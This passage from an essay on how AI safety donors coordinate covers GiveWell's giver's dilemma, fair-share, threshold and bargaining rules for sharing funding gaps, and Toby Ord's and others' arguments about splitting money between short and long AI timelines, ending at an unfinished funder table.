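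Clarke then asked users of two online forums whom they deferred to most on AI timelines, and 91 replied. The most common answers were themselves and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Clarke put Cotra in an "Open Philanthropy cluster" with Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano and a forecasting model called Bio Anchors, because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. A donor who averaged the main funder's view with those of forecasters in this cluster could easily count much the same reasoning several times. Clarke also suspected that some of the other people named were deferring to someone in the main clusters, which would mean even fewer independent sources. The respondents chose to take part and answered in October 2022, so the survey is weak evidence about whom donors trust now.

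The usual remedy is for people to say which kind of view they are giving. Zabel (2017), in *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'*, thought it best to state both views, but preferred the independent view to the all-things-considered one if only one is given. Several commenters on MichaelA's and Clarke's posts doubted that anyone could keep the two apart for long. Someone who hears a technical argument from a person they admire may believe they are judging the argument when they are mostly trusting the person. The donor whose average came to 81 percent should therefore ask the three researchers how they arrived at 95, and whose estimates they had seen beforehand.

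## GiveWell's giver's dilemma and the rules proposed for sharing gaps

Several donors often notice the same gap. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, a blog post from late 2014, describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who would each pay for a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she has no reason to give and can support something else. The same is true for Bob if he learns of Alice's plan. Each therefore gains by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to give first.

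Suppose the shared favourite has a $100 gap, and Alice and Bob have $100 each. Each thinks a dollar does 2 units of good at the favourite, 1 unit at their own second choice and none at the other's. If Alice fills the gap alone and Bob gives his $100 to his second choice, the result is worth 200 units to her and 300 to him. If they split the gap evenly and give the rest to their second choices, it is worth 250 to each. If both give everything to their second choices, it is worth 100 to each. *Philanthropic coordination* describes how the favourite can end up with nothing because each donor assumes the other will fund it.

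80,000 Hours compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because waiting seems to be the better choice whatever the other donor does. With these figures, it is closer to a game of chicken. Alice and Bob would each rather pay alone than leave the gap open, so each tries to convince the other that they won't pay.

There is a little evidence that donors wait to see whether others will give. In *Solving donation coordination problems*, a forum discussion of a fundraiser by Giving What We Can, 14 of the 29 people who answered a poll had held off at least partly to see whether others would reach the goal without them. Only one gave this as the main reason. In a smaller poll with more options, 12 of 13 said their main reason was that they weren't convinced the money would do the most good there. Waiting for others may therefore have influenced many of these donors without being the main reason most of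 them held off. The charity still expected to lose perhaps a month of staff time to the slower fundraising.

80,000 Hours pointed out in 2016 that waiting also encourages charities to run down or hide their reserves and to inflate their funding targets. A charity that needs $30 may get only $20 if it asks for $30, but the full $30 if it asks for $100. A donor who relies on these targets to find gaps will overestimate the need.

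### What GiveWell did in 2014

GiveWell thought Alice and Bob should ideally tell each other the truth and each pay half. Its own case was harder because it was advising both thousands of individual donors, most of whom give in December, and Good Ventures, which planned to give slightly more than all of them combined.

GiveWell had Good Ventures announce its grants before the giving season, using rough forecasts of what individuals would give. If the foundation had waited until individuals had finished giving and then brought each charity to exactly the total GiveWell wanted, it would have offset each individual's choice of charity, so that choice would have made no difference.

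GiveWell thought donors "canceling out" one another could be a good thing when a charity was running out of useful ways to spend more money, and acceptable or unavoidable over longer periods. But it wanted to prevent donors from offsetting each other's gifts within a season to hit an exact total. So it decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, and planned only to post a notice when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

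The third problem was a disagreement about how large a gap was. A donor had privately told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have set the maximum at $8.3 million. Because GiveWell knew about the plan, it could direct other people's money elsewhere and keep the total at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals, so that half of the donor's $1 million would add to what SCI raised.

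One reader suggested instead averaging the two stated maximums, weighted by the money on each side. This would have produced a similar target but rewarded exaggeration. By the reader's calculation, a donor who named a maximum of $25 million and gave $1 million could have raised the target by $4.35 million. GiveWell's midpoint was safer because its upper figure was what the donor could have achieved alone, which naming a larger maximum would not have changed.

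### Funging, matching and splitting

A year later, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies for a large donor facing many small ones. Under "funging", the large donor waits and fills whatever gap remains. Under matching, it gives a dollar for every dollar individuals give. Under splitting, it commits to giving a fair share of the gap, whatever the others do.

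GiveWell chose splitting. It wanted Good Ventures to fund the most valuable gaps in full, which would take $24.9 million, and to fund half of a wider set of gaps that also suited individual donors. The second sum was larger, so the recommendation came to about $44.4 million. GiveWell admitted that 50 percent was somewhat arbitrary, but basing the figure on what individuals were expected to give would have amounted to funging. The policy lasted one year. From 2016, Good Ventures gave according to a budget that did not depend on the size of the gaps.

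Economist S. Nageeb Ali thought splitting was defensible, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). The large donor moves first, and nobody has to negotiate with thousands of individuals. Ali expected funging to discourage small donors eventually, though they might take a couple of years to realise that their gifts made no difference. The notes also describe a mixed approach in which the large donor pays half the gap, waits, then pays half of what is left.

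The table applies these policies to a $10 million gap towards which individuals give $4 million.

| Large donor's policy | Large donor gives | Charity receives | What another $1 from an individual adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $6 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Matching | $4 million | $8 million | $2 |
| Splitting in half | $5 million | $9 million | $1 |
| Splitting, then half the remainder | $5.5 million | $9.5 million | 50 cents |

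The dollar in the splitting row may shrink over time. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that an unfilled gap often carries over to the next year. If a small donor gives a dollar now, next year's gap is a dollar smaller and the large donor's half of it is 50 cents smaller. The year after, the large donor saves another 25 cents, and so on until it has saved almost the whole dollar. This mostly doesn't apply to one-off opportunities, but it does apply to a student programme that will need the same money next year, so a donor who fills long-timeline gaps is especially exposed to it.

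The 50 percent figure drew criticism too. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, was troubled by the idea that a donor should protect its own interests by giving no more than its fair share. Another objection was that Good Ventures was so much larger than the other donors that its fair share was probably above 80 percent. Karnofsky, quoted in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, replied that individual giving would grow, but by less if Good Ventures paid for everything. He also guessed that the individuals' money would do less good elsewhere.

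*How should large donors coordinate with small donors* argues that if large donors fully funded their favourites, small donors would have more reason to look for new projects or start them. This seems more plausible for AI safety donors who already search for gaps than for GiveWell's typical user, who wants a reliable recommendation.

### Fair shares and thresholds

An invented case makes it easier to compare the rules for donors who can talk to each other. Asha expects transformative AI within ten years, and Bruno expects it to take decades. Each has $30,000 to give this year. Both think the best use of money is a six-month fellowship that trains safety researchers. The fellowship would help on either timeline and needs another $20,000. Asha's second choice is policy work inside AI companies, and Bruno's is a programme for university students.

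Under the fair-share rule, which 80,000 Hours credits to Nick Beckstead, donors who agree that a gap should be filled contribute in proportion to their total giving for the year. If one donor is giving $200 and another $100, they pay about $67 and $33 of a $100 gap. Asha and Bruno have equal budgets, so they pay $10,000 each. The current version limits each donor to half of a charity's budget, so that the charity doesn't depend on one funder.

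The rule works badly between a main funder and a single small donor. If the main funder gives $160 million a year and the small donor gives $20,000, her share of a $1 million gap is about $125, which is hardly worth the effort of coordinating. The cap can also leave part of a gap unfunded. Suppose the $1 million is the charity's whole budget, and small donors with $40 million between them all want to help. They owe $200,000 and the main funder owes $800,000, but the cap limits the main funder to $500,000, so $300,000 remains unfunded.

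The threshold rule, which 80,000 Hours credits to Cotton-Barratt, requires less discussion between donors. A donor who finds a project clearly above the community's bar gives to it at once, until the gap is filled or the donor reaches a cap. The cap was a third of the charity's budget in 2016 and is now half of the gap. If Asha finds the fellowship first, she pays $10,000 without asking anyone, and Bruno can pay the rest when he finds it. Each only has to compare the fellowship with the bar, not with every other project.

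This rule requires Asha to trust that Bruno will use the money she frees up well. In *Solving donation coordination problems*, one participant argued that donors tend to exaggerate how much better their own alternative is, and that a donor who thinks another's judgement is about as good as her own should usually just give. Asha may find that hard to accept, because she thinks the students Bruno will fund will graduate too late. Donors will also find it harder to agree on a common bar when one donor's best long-timeline project falls below the other's minimum.

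### The bargaining solution

80,000 Hours left open whether a donor who is keener on a charity should pay more than a proportional share. Cotton-Barratt and Leather proposed a formula to answer this, in preliminary work done mostly during a week of Leather's internship. They considered two donors who share a favourite charity but have different second choices, and who together have more money than the favourite can use.

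For each donor X, t measures how strongly they prefer the favourite:

tX = (favourite − other donor's second choice) / (own second choice − other donor's second choice)

Each term is the good that X thinks a dollar would do there. In other words, t is the value of a dollar to the favourite when a dollar to X's own second choice counts as 1 and a dollar to the other donor's second choice counts as 0. Suppose Asha rates a dollar at 5 for the fellowship, 4 for company policy work and 2 for the student programme. Bruno rates them at 7, 1 and 6. Then

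tA = (5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1.5

tB = (7 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 1.2

The formula uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If Asha pays a fraction x of the gap, each dollar of it gains her tA and costs her x, which she would otherwise have given to policy work. Bruno gains tB and gives up 1 − x. The product (tA − x)(tB − 1 + x) is largest when

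x = (1 + tA − tB) / 2

With these figures, x is (1 + 1.5 − 1.2) / 2 = 0.65. Asha pays 65 percent of the gap, or $13,000, and Bruno pays $7,000. For each dollar of the gap filled, each donor gains the equivalent of $0.85 given to their own second choice.

If the gap is too large for either donor alone, each first pays the part that the other cannot afford. For a $40,000 gap, that would be $10,000 each, and they would split the remaining $20,000 in the same 65:35 ratio. If the formula gives more than 1, because one donor cares far more about the favourite, that donor pays for everything.

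Asha pays more because she minds Bruno's second choice less than he minds hers. If she rated the student programme at 3 instead of 2, tA would be 2 and she would pay 90 percent. If she pretended to think it worthless, tA would be 1.25 and her share would fall to 52.5 percent, saving her $2,500. Donors can therefore save money by sounding more partisan about timelines than they are, so Asha and Bruno can use the formula only if they trust each other's ratings.

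Its starting point is also debatable. It measures gains against a world in which the fellowship gets nothing, but each donor would rather pay the whole $20,000 than let that happen. A donor known to be willing to pay has little bargaining power, which is why Alice and Bob hid their plans.

### Donors who want a balance

Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences*, avoid the problem of exaggeration by assuming that each donor wants several charities funded in fixed proportions and judges the result by whichever charity is furthest behind. If w is the share a donor wants a charity to have, and x is what it receives from everyone, her satisfaction is the smallest value of x/w among the charities she cares about. More money for a charity that isn't furthest behind therefore doesn't raise her satisfaction. Economists call these Leontief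 preferences.

In the paper's example, one donor supports charities including C, and another has $100 and wants to support C and D. The second donor should give all $100 to D, because the first already supports C. To put figures on this, suppose the first donor has $900 and wants A, B and C to receive equal amounts, while the second wants C and D to receive equal amounts. If they ignore each other, A and B get $300 each, C gets $350 and D gets $50. The second donor's satisfaction depends on D's $50. If she gives all $100 to D, the totals are $300, $300, $300 and $100. This doubles D's funding and leaves the first donor no worse off, because the extra $50 at C was no use to him while A and B had only $300 each.

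Here gap-filling is cooperative. Brandt and colleagues prove that, for donors with these preferences, their mechanism always finds a division of this kind:

- The result is efficient, so no other division would make one donor better off without making another worse off.
- No donor or group of donors has a reason to redirect their money afterwards.
- Donors cannot gain by misstating their preferences, even if they do it as a group.
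- Only one division is a Lindahl equilibrium, meaning that everyone would choose it if each donor faced a suitable personal price for each charity, and the mechanism returns that division.

The division also maximises the product of the donors' satisfaction, with each donor weighted by how much they give. An organiser can compute it from everyone's preferences. Donors can also reach it themselves if each keeps moving their money to the best place given what the others are doing. To do this, they need to see the running totals and be able to move their donations before the charities spend them.

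The efficiency result depends on the donors' preferences. Suppose the fellowship could use any amount of money, Asha cares equally about the fellowship and policy work, and Bruno cares equally about the fellowship and the student programme. If each responds to the other, all three projects end up with $20,000. With Leontief preferences, that is the best they can do together. With logarithmic returns, both would prefer $30,000 for the fellowship and $15,000 for each of the others, because 30 × 15 is more than 20 × 20. But each would then be tempted to move money back to their own second choice and rely on the other to support the fellowship. In this case they do face a prisoner's dilemma, and they need an agreement they can trust.

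Returns in AI safety are probably closer to logarithmic. Another dollar for the fellowship still does some good even when policy work is short of money. Donors who simply fill gaps are therefore likely to give too little to work that helps on both timelines.

The table compares what the rules require of Asha and Bruno.

| Rule | Who pays for the $20,000 gap | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share | $10,000 each | Disclosure of budgets, and honesty about who wants the project funded |
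| Threshold | Whoever finds it first pays $10,000, then the other pays the rest | A common bar and trust in each other's judgement |
| Bargaining solution | Asha $13,000, Bruno $7,000 | Honest ratings of all three projects |
| Brandt and colleagues' mechanism | Depends on the balance each wants | Disclosure of preferred proportions, and an organiser or repeated chances to revise |

### When donors want opposite splits

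Asha and Bruno have a gap to share as long as they both like the fellowship. Suppose instead that they can choose only between short-timeline and long-timeline work. Asha wants 80 percent of their joint $60,000 to go to short-timeline work, and Bruno wants 40 percent. If both fill gaps, the money is split 50:50, as it was for Kaufman's fund managers.

The mechanism also gives 50:50. It is still truthful, since Bruno already has all his money on the side he favours and cannot move the total further by exaggerating. It is also still efficient, but so is any share between 40 and 80 percent, because a change that pleases one donor displeases the other. The two donors are competing when they fill gaps in this case, and reporting honestly does not lead them to a compromise.

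GiveWell's compromise over SCI suggests settling such a contest at the midpoint. In the $200 million field, short timelines got 80 percent when the main funder adjusted to the small donors, and 64 percent when only the small donors adjusted. The midpoint is 72 percent, which happens to match the result of sincere giving.

To reach it, the small donors would give their $40 million to long timelines, and the main funder would cut its own long-timeline grants from $32 million to $16 million instead of to nothing. The small donors would have to disclose their plans and trust the main funder not to cut further. Like the SCI donor, they would keep half of what they could have gained by moving last, which would give them a reason to disclose their plans again the following year.

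## Toby Ord's 2026 argument that the field neglects long timelines

Toby Ord suspects that AI safety has a gap in work suited to long timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2026, he argued that people working on the AI transition probably underrate projects that need five years or more to produce benefits. He asks funders and career advisers to think about the whole portfolio of work, which donors who want to fill gaps also need to do first. He does not tell anyone to give everything to the neglected side.

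### The case for a wide distribution

Ord begins by pointing out that experts disagree, so anyone who commits to a narrow range of years has to assume that nearly all the well-informed people outside it are wrong. Many of those experts are also very unsure of their own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. Yet in the forecast that *Broad Timelines* reproduces, he gave only a 27 percent chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, around the peak of his distribution. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

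Ord splits this forecast by US presidential term. Kokotajlo gave the current term 28 percent, the next one 35 percent and the one after that 13 percent, which left 24 percent for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would plan for the wrong one about two times in three.

Ord thinks policymakers are prone to two mistakes when AI timelines are uncertain. Some will use the uncertainty to justify believing whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the evidence to settle, which probably won't happen until there is only time for a rushed response.

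A wide distribution over AI timelines is a reason not to spend the field's whole budget on either short or long timelines, but it does not by itself show that anyone is neglecting long ones. A 90:10 split in favor of short timelines could still be ideal if work has far more leverage when AI comes soon. To show neglect, Ord also has to describe what people are doing now.

### Who hedges too little

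Ord thinks the world as a whole does too little about the possibility that AI will come early, when people are least prepared. He wants governments, academics and civil society to give short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. But people who already specialise in AI risk hedge strongly against early AI, and he sees a risk that they have gone beyond hedging and are betting on it.

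His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, though he isn't sure, because "it is hard to know the full portfolio of work". Pleas are a poor substitute for spending figures, since people plead hardest for work they think is underfunded. One reader of the essay also doubted that the community was hedging well against early AI, complaining that a lot of research on problems other than alignment never addresses how to solve them if AI came soon. Work that is popular among people with short timelines can still take a decade to produce results.

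Ord claims that short timelines get too little of what humanity as a whole spends, but that long timelines may be neglected within the specialist community. A donor looking for gaps should count the money that could pay for the same opportunities, as in Todd's comparison of causes. A government that ignores advanced AI pays for neither company policy work nor student programmes, so the returns on both depend largely on how the community divides its own spending between short and long timelines. The world's neglect of short timelines also makes it more valuable to persuade governments to prepare for early AI. That persuasion is short-timeline work, and a donor can include its value in her estimate of leverage.

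### What slow projects can achieve

Ord's list of slow work includes founding a research field or an organisation, foundational research, completing a PhD, advancing in government and training promising students. Most of these achieve less than quicker options over three years, but some grow over a longer period. Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners.

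Ord picked these successes in hindsight, so they show how much a slow project can achieve, but not how often such projects succeed. The founders also turned out to have ten years or more, which nobody starting in 2026 can count on.

Ord also argues that if AI arrives late, it will arrive in a different world. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, the leading AI companies may have changed, and China may make its own advanced chips. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be more open to approaches that would fail today and spend less time following daily AI news.

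### Leverage on each side

Delaney draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He argues that if AI comes soon, people can predict fairly well who will build it and how, and can aim their work accurately, but if it comes after a long slump and from a new technology, it is less clear what anyone should do now. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Broad Timelines*, also thought it easier to target work at short timelines, because less will have changed. This is a good reason to avoid detailed plans for 2040, but a much weaker reason to avoid training people, who can adapt to whatever they find.

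Neglectedness also favours focusing on short timelines. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on its safety, so each of them contributes more. On longer timelines, Forethought expects governments and philanthropists to notice the problem and spend more, which makes the world more likely to cope without any one donor. A donor who fills gaps should count only the people and money that will arrive later when she estimates her leverage, to avoid counting today's crowding twice.

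Whether short or long timelines offer more leverage depends on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Delaney points out that someone who thinks it unlikely will probably find most of the danger in unusually short timelines, and so should work on those if they mainly want to prevent catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may instead favor work on longer timelines, because the world probably survives only if it gets more time. Work does the most good in the timelines where the outcome could still go either way, and these two people disagree about which those are.

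People and institutions also grow with time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, the community would become between two and six times as large. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence later. Delaney adds that advocates of regulation may do better under a future US government than under the Trump administration.

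These arguments have no common unit, and Delaney finds it hard to know which way they point overall. Greenblatt agrees that people should plan with a wide distribution over timelines, but he thinks most of them should focus on short ones, partly because work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early.

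### Forethought's numerical estimates

Forethought tried to put numbers on one part of the problem. It divides the ways of improving the long-run future into two:

benefit of preventing an AI takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

benefit of improving that future = increase in its value × probability of avoiding a takeover

People who argue that short timelines have more leverage usually compare only the reduction in risk. But a takeover prevented in 2027 may save a better or worse future than one prevented in 2035. To compare these futures, two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance that a world without a takeover would reach a near-best future. They made estimates for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, and assumed that any one of four failures would prevent a near-best future. The last row multiplies the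 four estimates above it.

| Estimate (Mia / Will) | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people seizing nearly all resources is avoided | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
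| Chance of a near-best future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Mia's overall figures are four to five times Will's, but both value preventing a takeover most in 2035. Forethought reports that preventing one in 2035 is worth 29 percent more than in 2027 by Mia's estimates and 54 percent more by Will's. Compared with 2045, it is worth 93 percent more by Mia's estimates and 58 percent more by Will's. The 93 percent comes from an arithmetic error. Forethought lists Mia's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.157, which reduces 2035's advantage over 2045 to about 75 percent.

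The future looks worse in the 2027 scenario mainly because a sudden leap in AI makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and in the 2045 scenario mainly because China is more likely to lead. Mia puts China's chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals at 10 percent in 2027, 30 percent in 2035 and 50 percent in 2045, and thinks a Chinese lead would end in extreme concentration of power about half the time. One reader saw no reason to expect the United States to lose its lead at all. If China's chance stayed at 10 percent and the United States gained the difference, the first row of Mia's 2045 column would rise to about 90 percent and the total to 0.19, still well below 0.27, although China's influence also lowers some of her other estimates.

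Forethought calls many of these numbers guesses and says the same exercise on another day could have favoured short timelines. They are most useful for showing what a claim about leverage requires. On these estimates, work would have 1.5 times as much leverage if timelines are short, as in the 70:30 example, only if a unit of work reduced takeover risk by about 2 to 2.3 times as much in 2027 as in 2035. If it reduced the risk equally in both years, leverage would favour 2035, and the ideal share for short timelines in that example would fall from 50 percent to about a third.

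Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. It thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field can probably reduce risk enough on short timelines to justify working on them. It recommends that funders trying to prevent a takeover focus on scenarios closer to 2035, and it tentatively recommends 2045 for anyone trying to improve the future in other ways. Its advice to funders rests largely on the difficulty of spending tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry, which is not a problem for a donor with $20,000. Forethought also expects that money could one day pay for large numbers of AI researchers to work on safety, but that is a reason to save money until then rather than fund long-timeline projects now.

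### Whether long-timeline work can wait

One reply to Delaney's list is that the field should do short-timeline work first and turn to long-timeline work later if transformative AI still hasn't arrived. This is because little is lost by delaying the work if timelines are long, but it has to happen now if they are short. Delaney similarly argues that preparing for early AI keeps options open, since people who do so will have time to change their plans if it comes late.

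The argument for waiting works well for anything that money can buy quickly. For example, a policy report for the 2040s will be easier to write in the late 2030s, when its author knows more. The argument fails for anything that has to grow, such as a student programme, or that has to happen in sequence, such as a treaty that may need years of smaller agreements first.

Forethought's growth rates give a sense of how much a late start matters. If a community grows by 10 percent a year, starting five years late will leave it at 62 percent of the size it would otherwise have been at any later date. At 25 percent a year, it will be only a third of the size. Extra money can make up some of the difference, but it cannot give a new recruit five years of experience. A gap-filler can therefore safely leave some long-timeline projects until later, but she should fund others now or not at all, including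 much of Ord's list.

### Where the advice changes sides

In the 70:30 example, short timelines have a 40 percent chance and 1.5 times the leverage, so the ideal split is 50:50 and a donor should fund long timelines. The advice changes once the ideal share for short timelines passes the 70 percent that they already get. With logarithmic returns, that happens when

(probability of short × leverage of short) / (probability of long × leverage of long) > 70 / 30

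The advice flips if the probability of short timelines passes about 61 percent while leverage stays at 1.5, or if leverage passes 3.5 to 1 while the probability stays at 40 percent. The table gives the threshold probability under other assumptions. The last column assumes that each short-timeline dollar also does as much for a long-timeline world as 10 cents of long-timeline money.

| Leverage of short timelines relative to long | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns with 10 cents of overlap |
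|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 54% | 43% | 46% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 30% | 33% |

Moderate changes in two inputs can together reverse the advice. Long timelines remain underfunded if only the probability rises from 40 to 55 percent, or if only leverage rises from 1.5 to 2. If both rise, short timelines become the better choice.

Greenblatt's belief that short-timeline work transfers well to long timelines can matter as much as his forecast. In March he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years at 50 percent. With leverage of 1.5, the ideal share for short timelines is then 60 percent, so a field that spends 70 percent on them is spending too much. But if each short-timeline dollar is also worth a little over 14 cents in a long-timeline world, he should still fund short timelines.

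### The forecasts of November 2026

Ord's figures date from the spring. In early November, many forecasters shortened their timelines after the evaluation organisation METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside one leading company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused some 80 percent of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

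Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, had already shortened their timelines in the spring. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The forecast that Ord reproduced had given a 28 percent chance of a similar milestone by January 2029, a year later.

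Others moved in the same direction:

- Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).
- The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, would earlier in the year have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.
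- Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remained more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave 10 to 20 percent to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, within about three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Ord had quoted him as saying 2045 for all remote work.

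The largest change to Ord's figures is in the near term. His 80 percent interval began three years out, which left about a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by March 2029. Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, now gives up to about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion by about the same date. Ord's median of 2038 is less at odds with Erdil's forecast, since it is still earlier than Erdil's median.

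Ord suggested that mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra would be reasonable. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is not a full probability distribution, so a rough mix can include only Kokotajlo and Erdil. For Erdil, the table interpolates linearly between 20 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2040, his median. For Kokotajlo, it uses 50 percent by 2029 and spreads the rest as in his spring forecast. Ord's ten-year figure is a linear interpolation between his 20 percent for the next five years and his median. The ideal shares assume logarithmic returns and leverage of 1.5.

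| Forecast | AI within five years | Ideal share for short timelines | AI within ten years | Ideal share for short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | 20% | 27% | 41% | 51% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 28% | 37% | 41% | 51% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | 68% | 76% | 83% | 88% |
| Equal mix of Erdil and Kokotajlo | 48% | 58% | 62% | 71% |

If the field gives 70 percent to short timelines, Ord and Erdil should fund long ones, and Kokotajlo should fund short ones. The mix of their forecasts favours long timelines if "short" means five years. If it means ten, the mix is almost exactly at the point where the advice changes, and using Erdil's 10 percent instead of his 20 makes it favour long timelines again. But a donor who changes the cutoff must also reclassify the field's spending, so the 70:30 split may no longer hold.

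Several of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but a donor needs probabilities that account for a possible slowdown. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a slowdown that pushes transformative AI beyond ten years, the 62 percent in the table falls to 56 percent, and long timelines are underfunded again.

The agreement among the November forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo, Patel and Cotra all relied on METR's report. The past record does favour people with shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone's forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow, and that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had been furthest behind. But those forecasts were about near-term progress, so their record is only indirect evidence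 about when transformative AI will arrive.

METR's report is relevant to leverage as well as likelihood. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took it as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow once AI automates AI research. Forethought expects a faster explosion to raise the risk of a takeover and leave institutions less time to react. A faster explosion also makes extreme concentration of power more likely, which lowers the value of the future a donor would be saving. So the report clearly supports shorter timelines, but its net effect on leverage is unclear.

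When donors change their forecasts, the field's spending may change too. If the split moves from 70:30 to 80:20, the probability at which a gap-filler should switch to short timelines rises from 61 to 73 percent. A donor who updates her forecast in November but uses the spring's split could fund work that others have already covered.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought an AI able to take over AI research was somewhat less than 50 percent likely to arrive in 2027, and worried that some people were overreacting. He called a plan bad if it assumes the world has until after 2027, and equally bad if it needs the crucial events to happen that year and has no fallback. A single project often can't meet both demands, but a field can if some projects are ready in 2027 and others continue if nothing happens then.

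### Books, careers and school pupils

Ord applies his distribution to his own choice of projects. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it, and a year or more for readers to respond. Since he puts only a one-in-five chance on transformative AI arriving within those five years, that possibility reduces the book's expected value by 20 percent.

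The calculation assumes that the book is worthless if AI comes first and keeps its full value if AI comes later. By the estimates in the table, the book would keep 72 percent of its value on Erdil's forecast, 52 percent on the mix and 32 percent on Kokotajlo's. If the alternative pays off at once, the book remains the author's best option as long as it was originally more than 1.25 times as valuable on Ord's forecast, about 1.9 times on the mix or about 3.1 times on Kokotajlo's. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. The share would be lower with the November forecasts, but a researcher with one outstanding slow project could still be right to pursue it.

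Slow projects have another drawback. Ord expects AI safety to be more neglected now than it will be later, so a researcher who could do useful work today but instead writes a book or finishes a doctorate misses some of the years when that work would be most valuable. He thinks that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

Delaney thinks people should specialise even if they all share the same forecast. Staff at the leading AI companies and people in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school pupils on longer ones. Because of comparative advantage, a company researcher may do more good by staying on short timelines even when long ones are underfunded.

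A pupil's need for training can outweigh a very large advantage for work on short timelines. Suppose the chance of short timelines in the 70:30 example rises to 90 percent, with leverage still at 1.5. Work on short timelines then does nearly six times as much good for someone equally suited to both. A 16-year-old should still prepare for long timelines unless he could do at least a sixth as much in time for short ones as he could once trained. If "short" means two years, he will barely have finished school, and very few pupils could do that much. A donor can give money without that training, so she can share the pupil's forecast and still have good reason to fund the company researcher.

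## Small AI safety donors in 2025 and 2026

A donor who has chosen an ideal split still needs to know how the field divides its money. In 2026 she can roughly estimate the total from what funders publish, but their grant lists do not show which timeline each grant serves.

### Who pays for AI safety

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of public information from the middle of the year, gives these estimates in millions of dollars:

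| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
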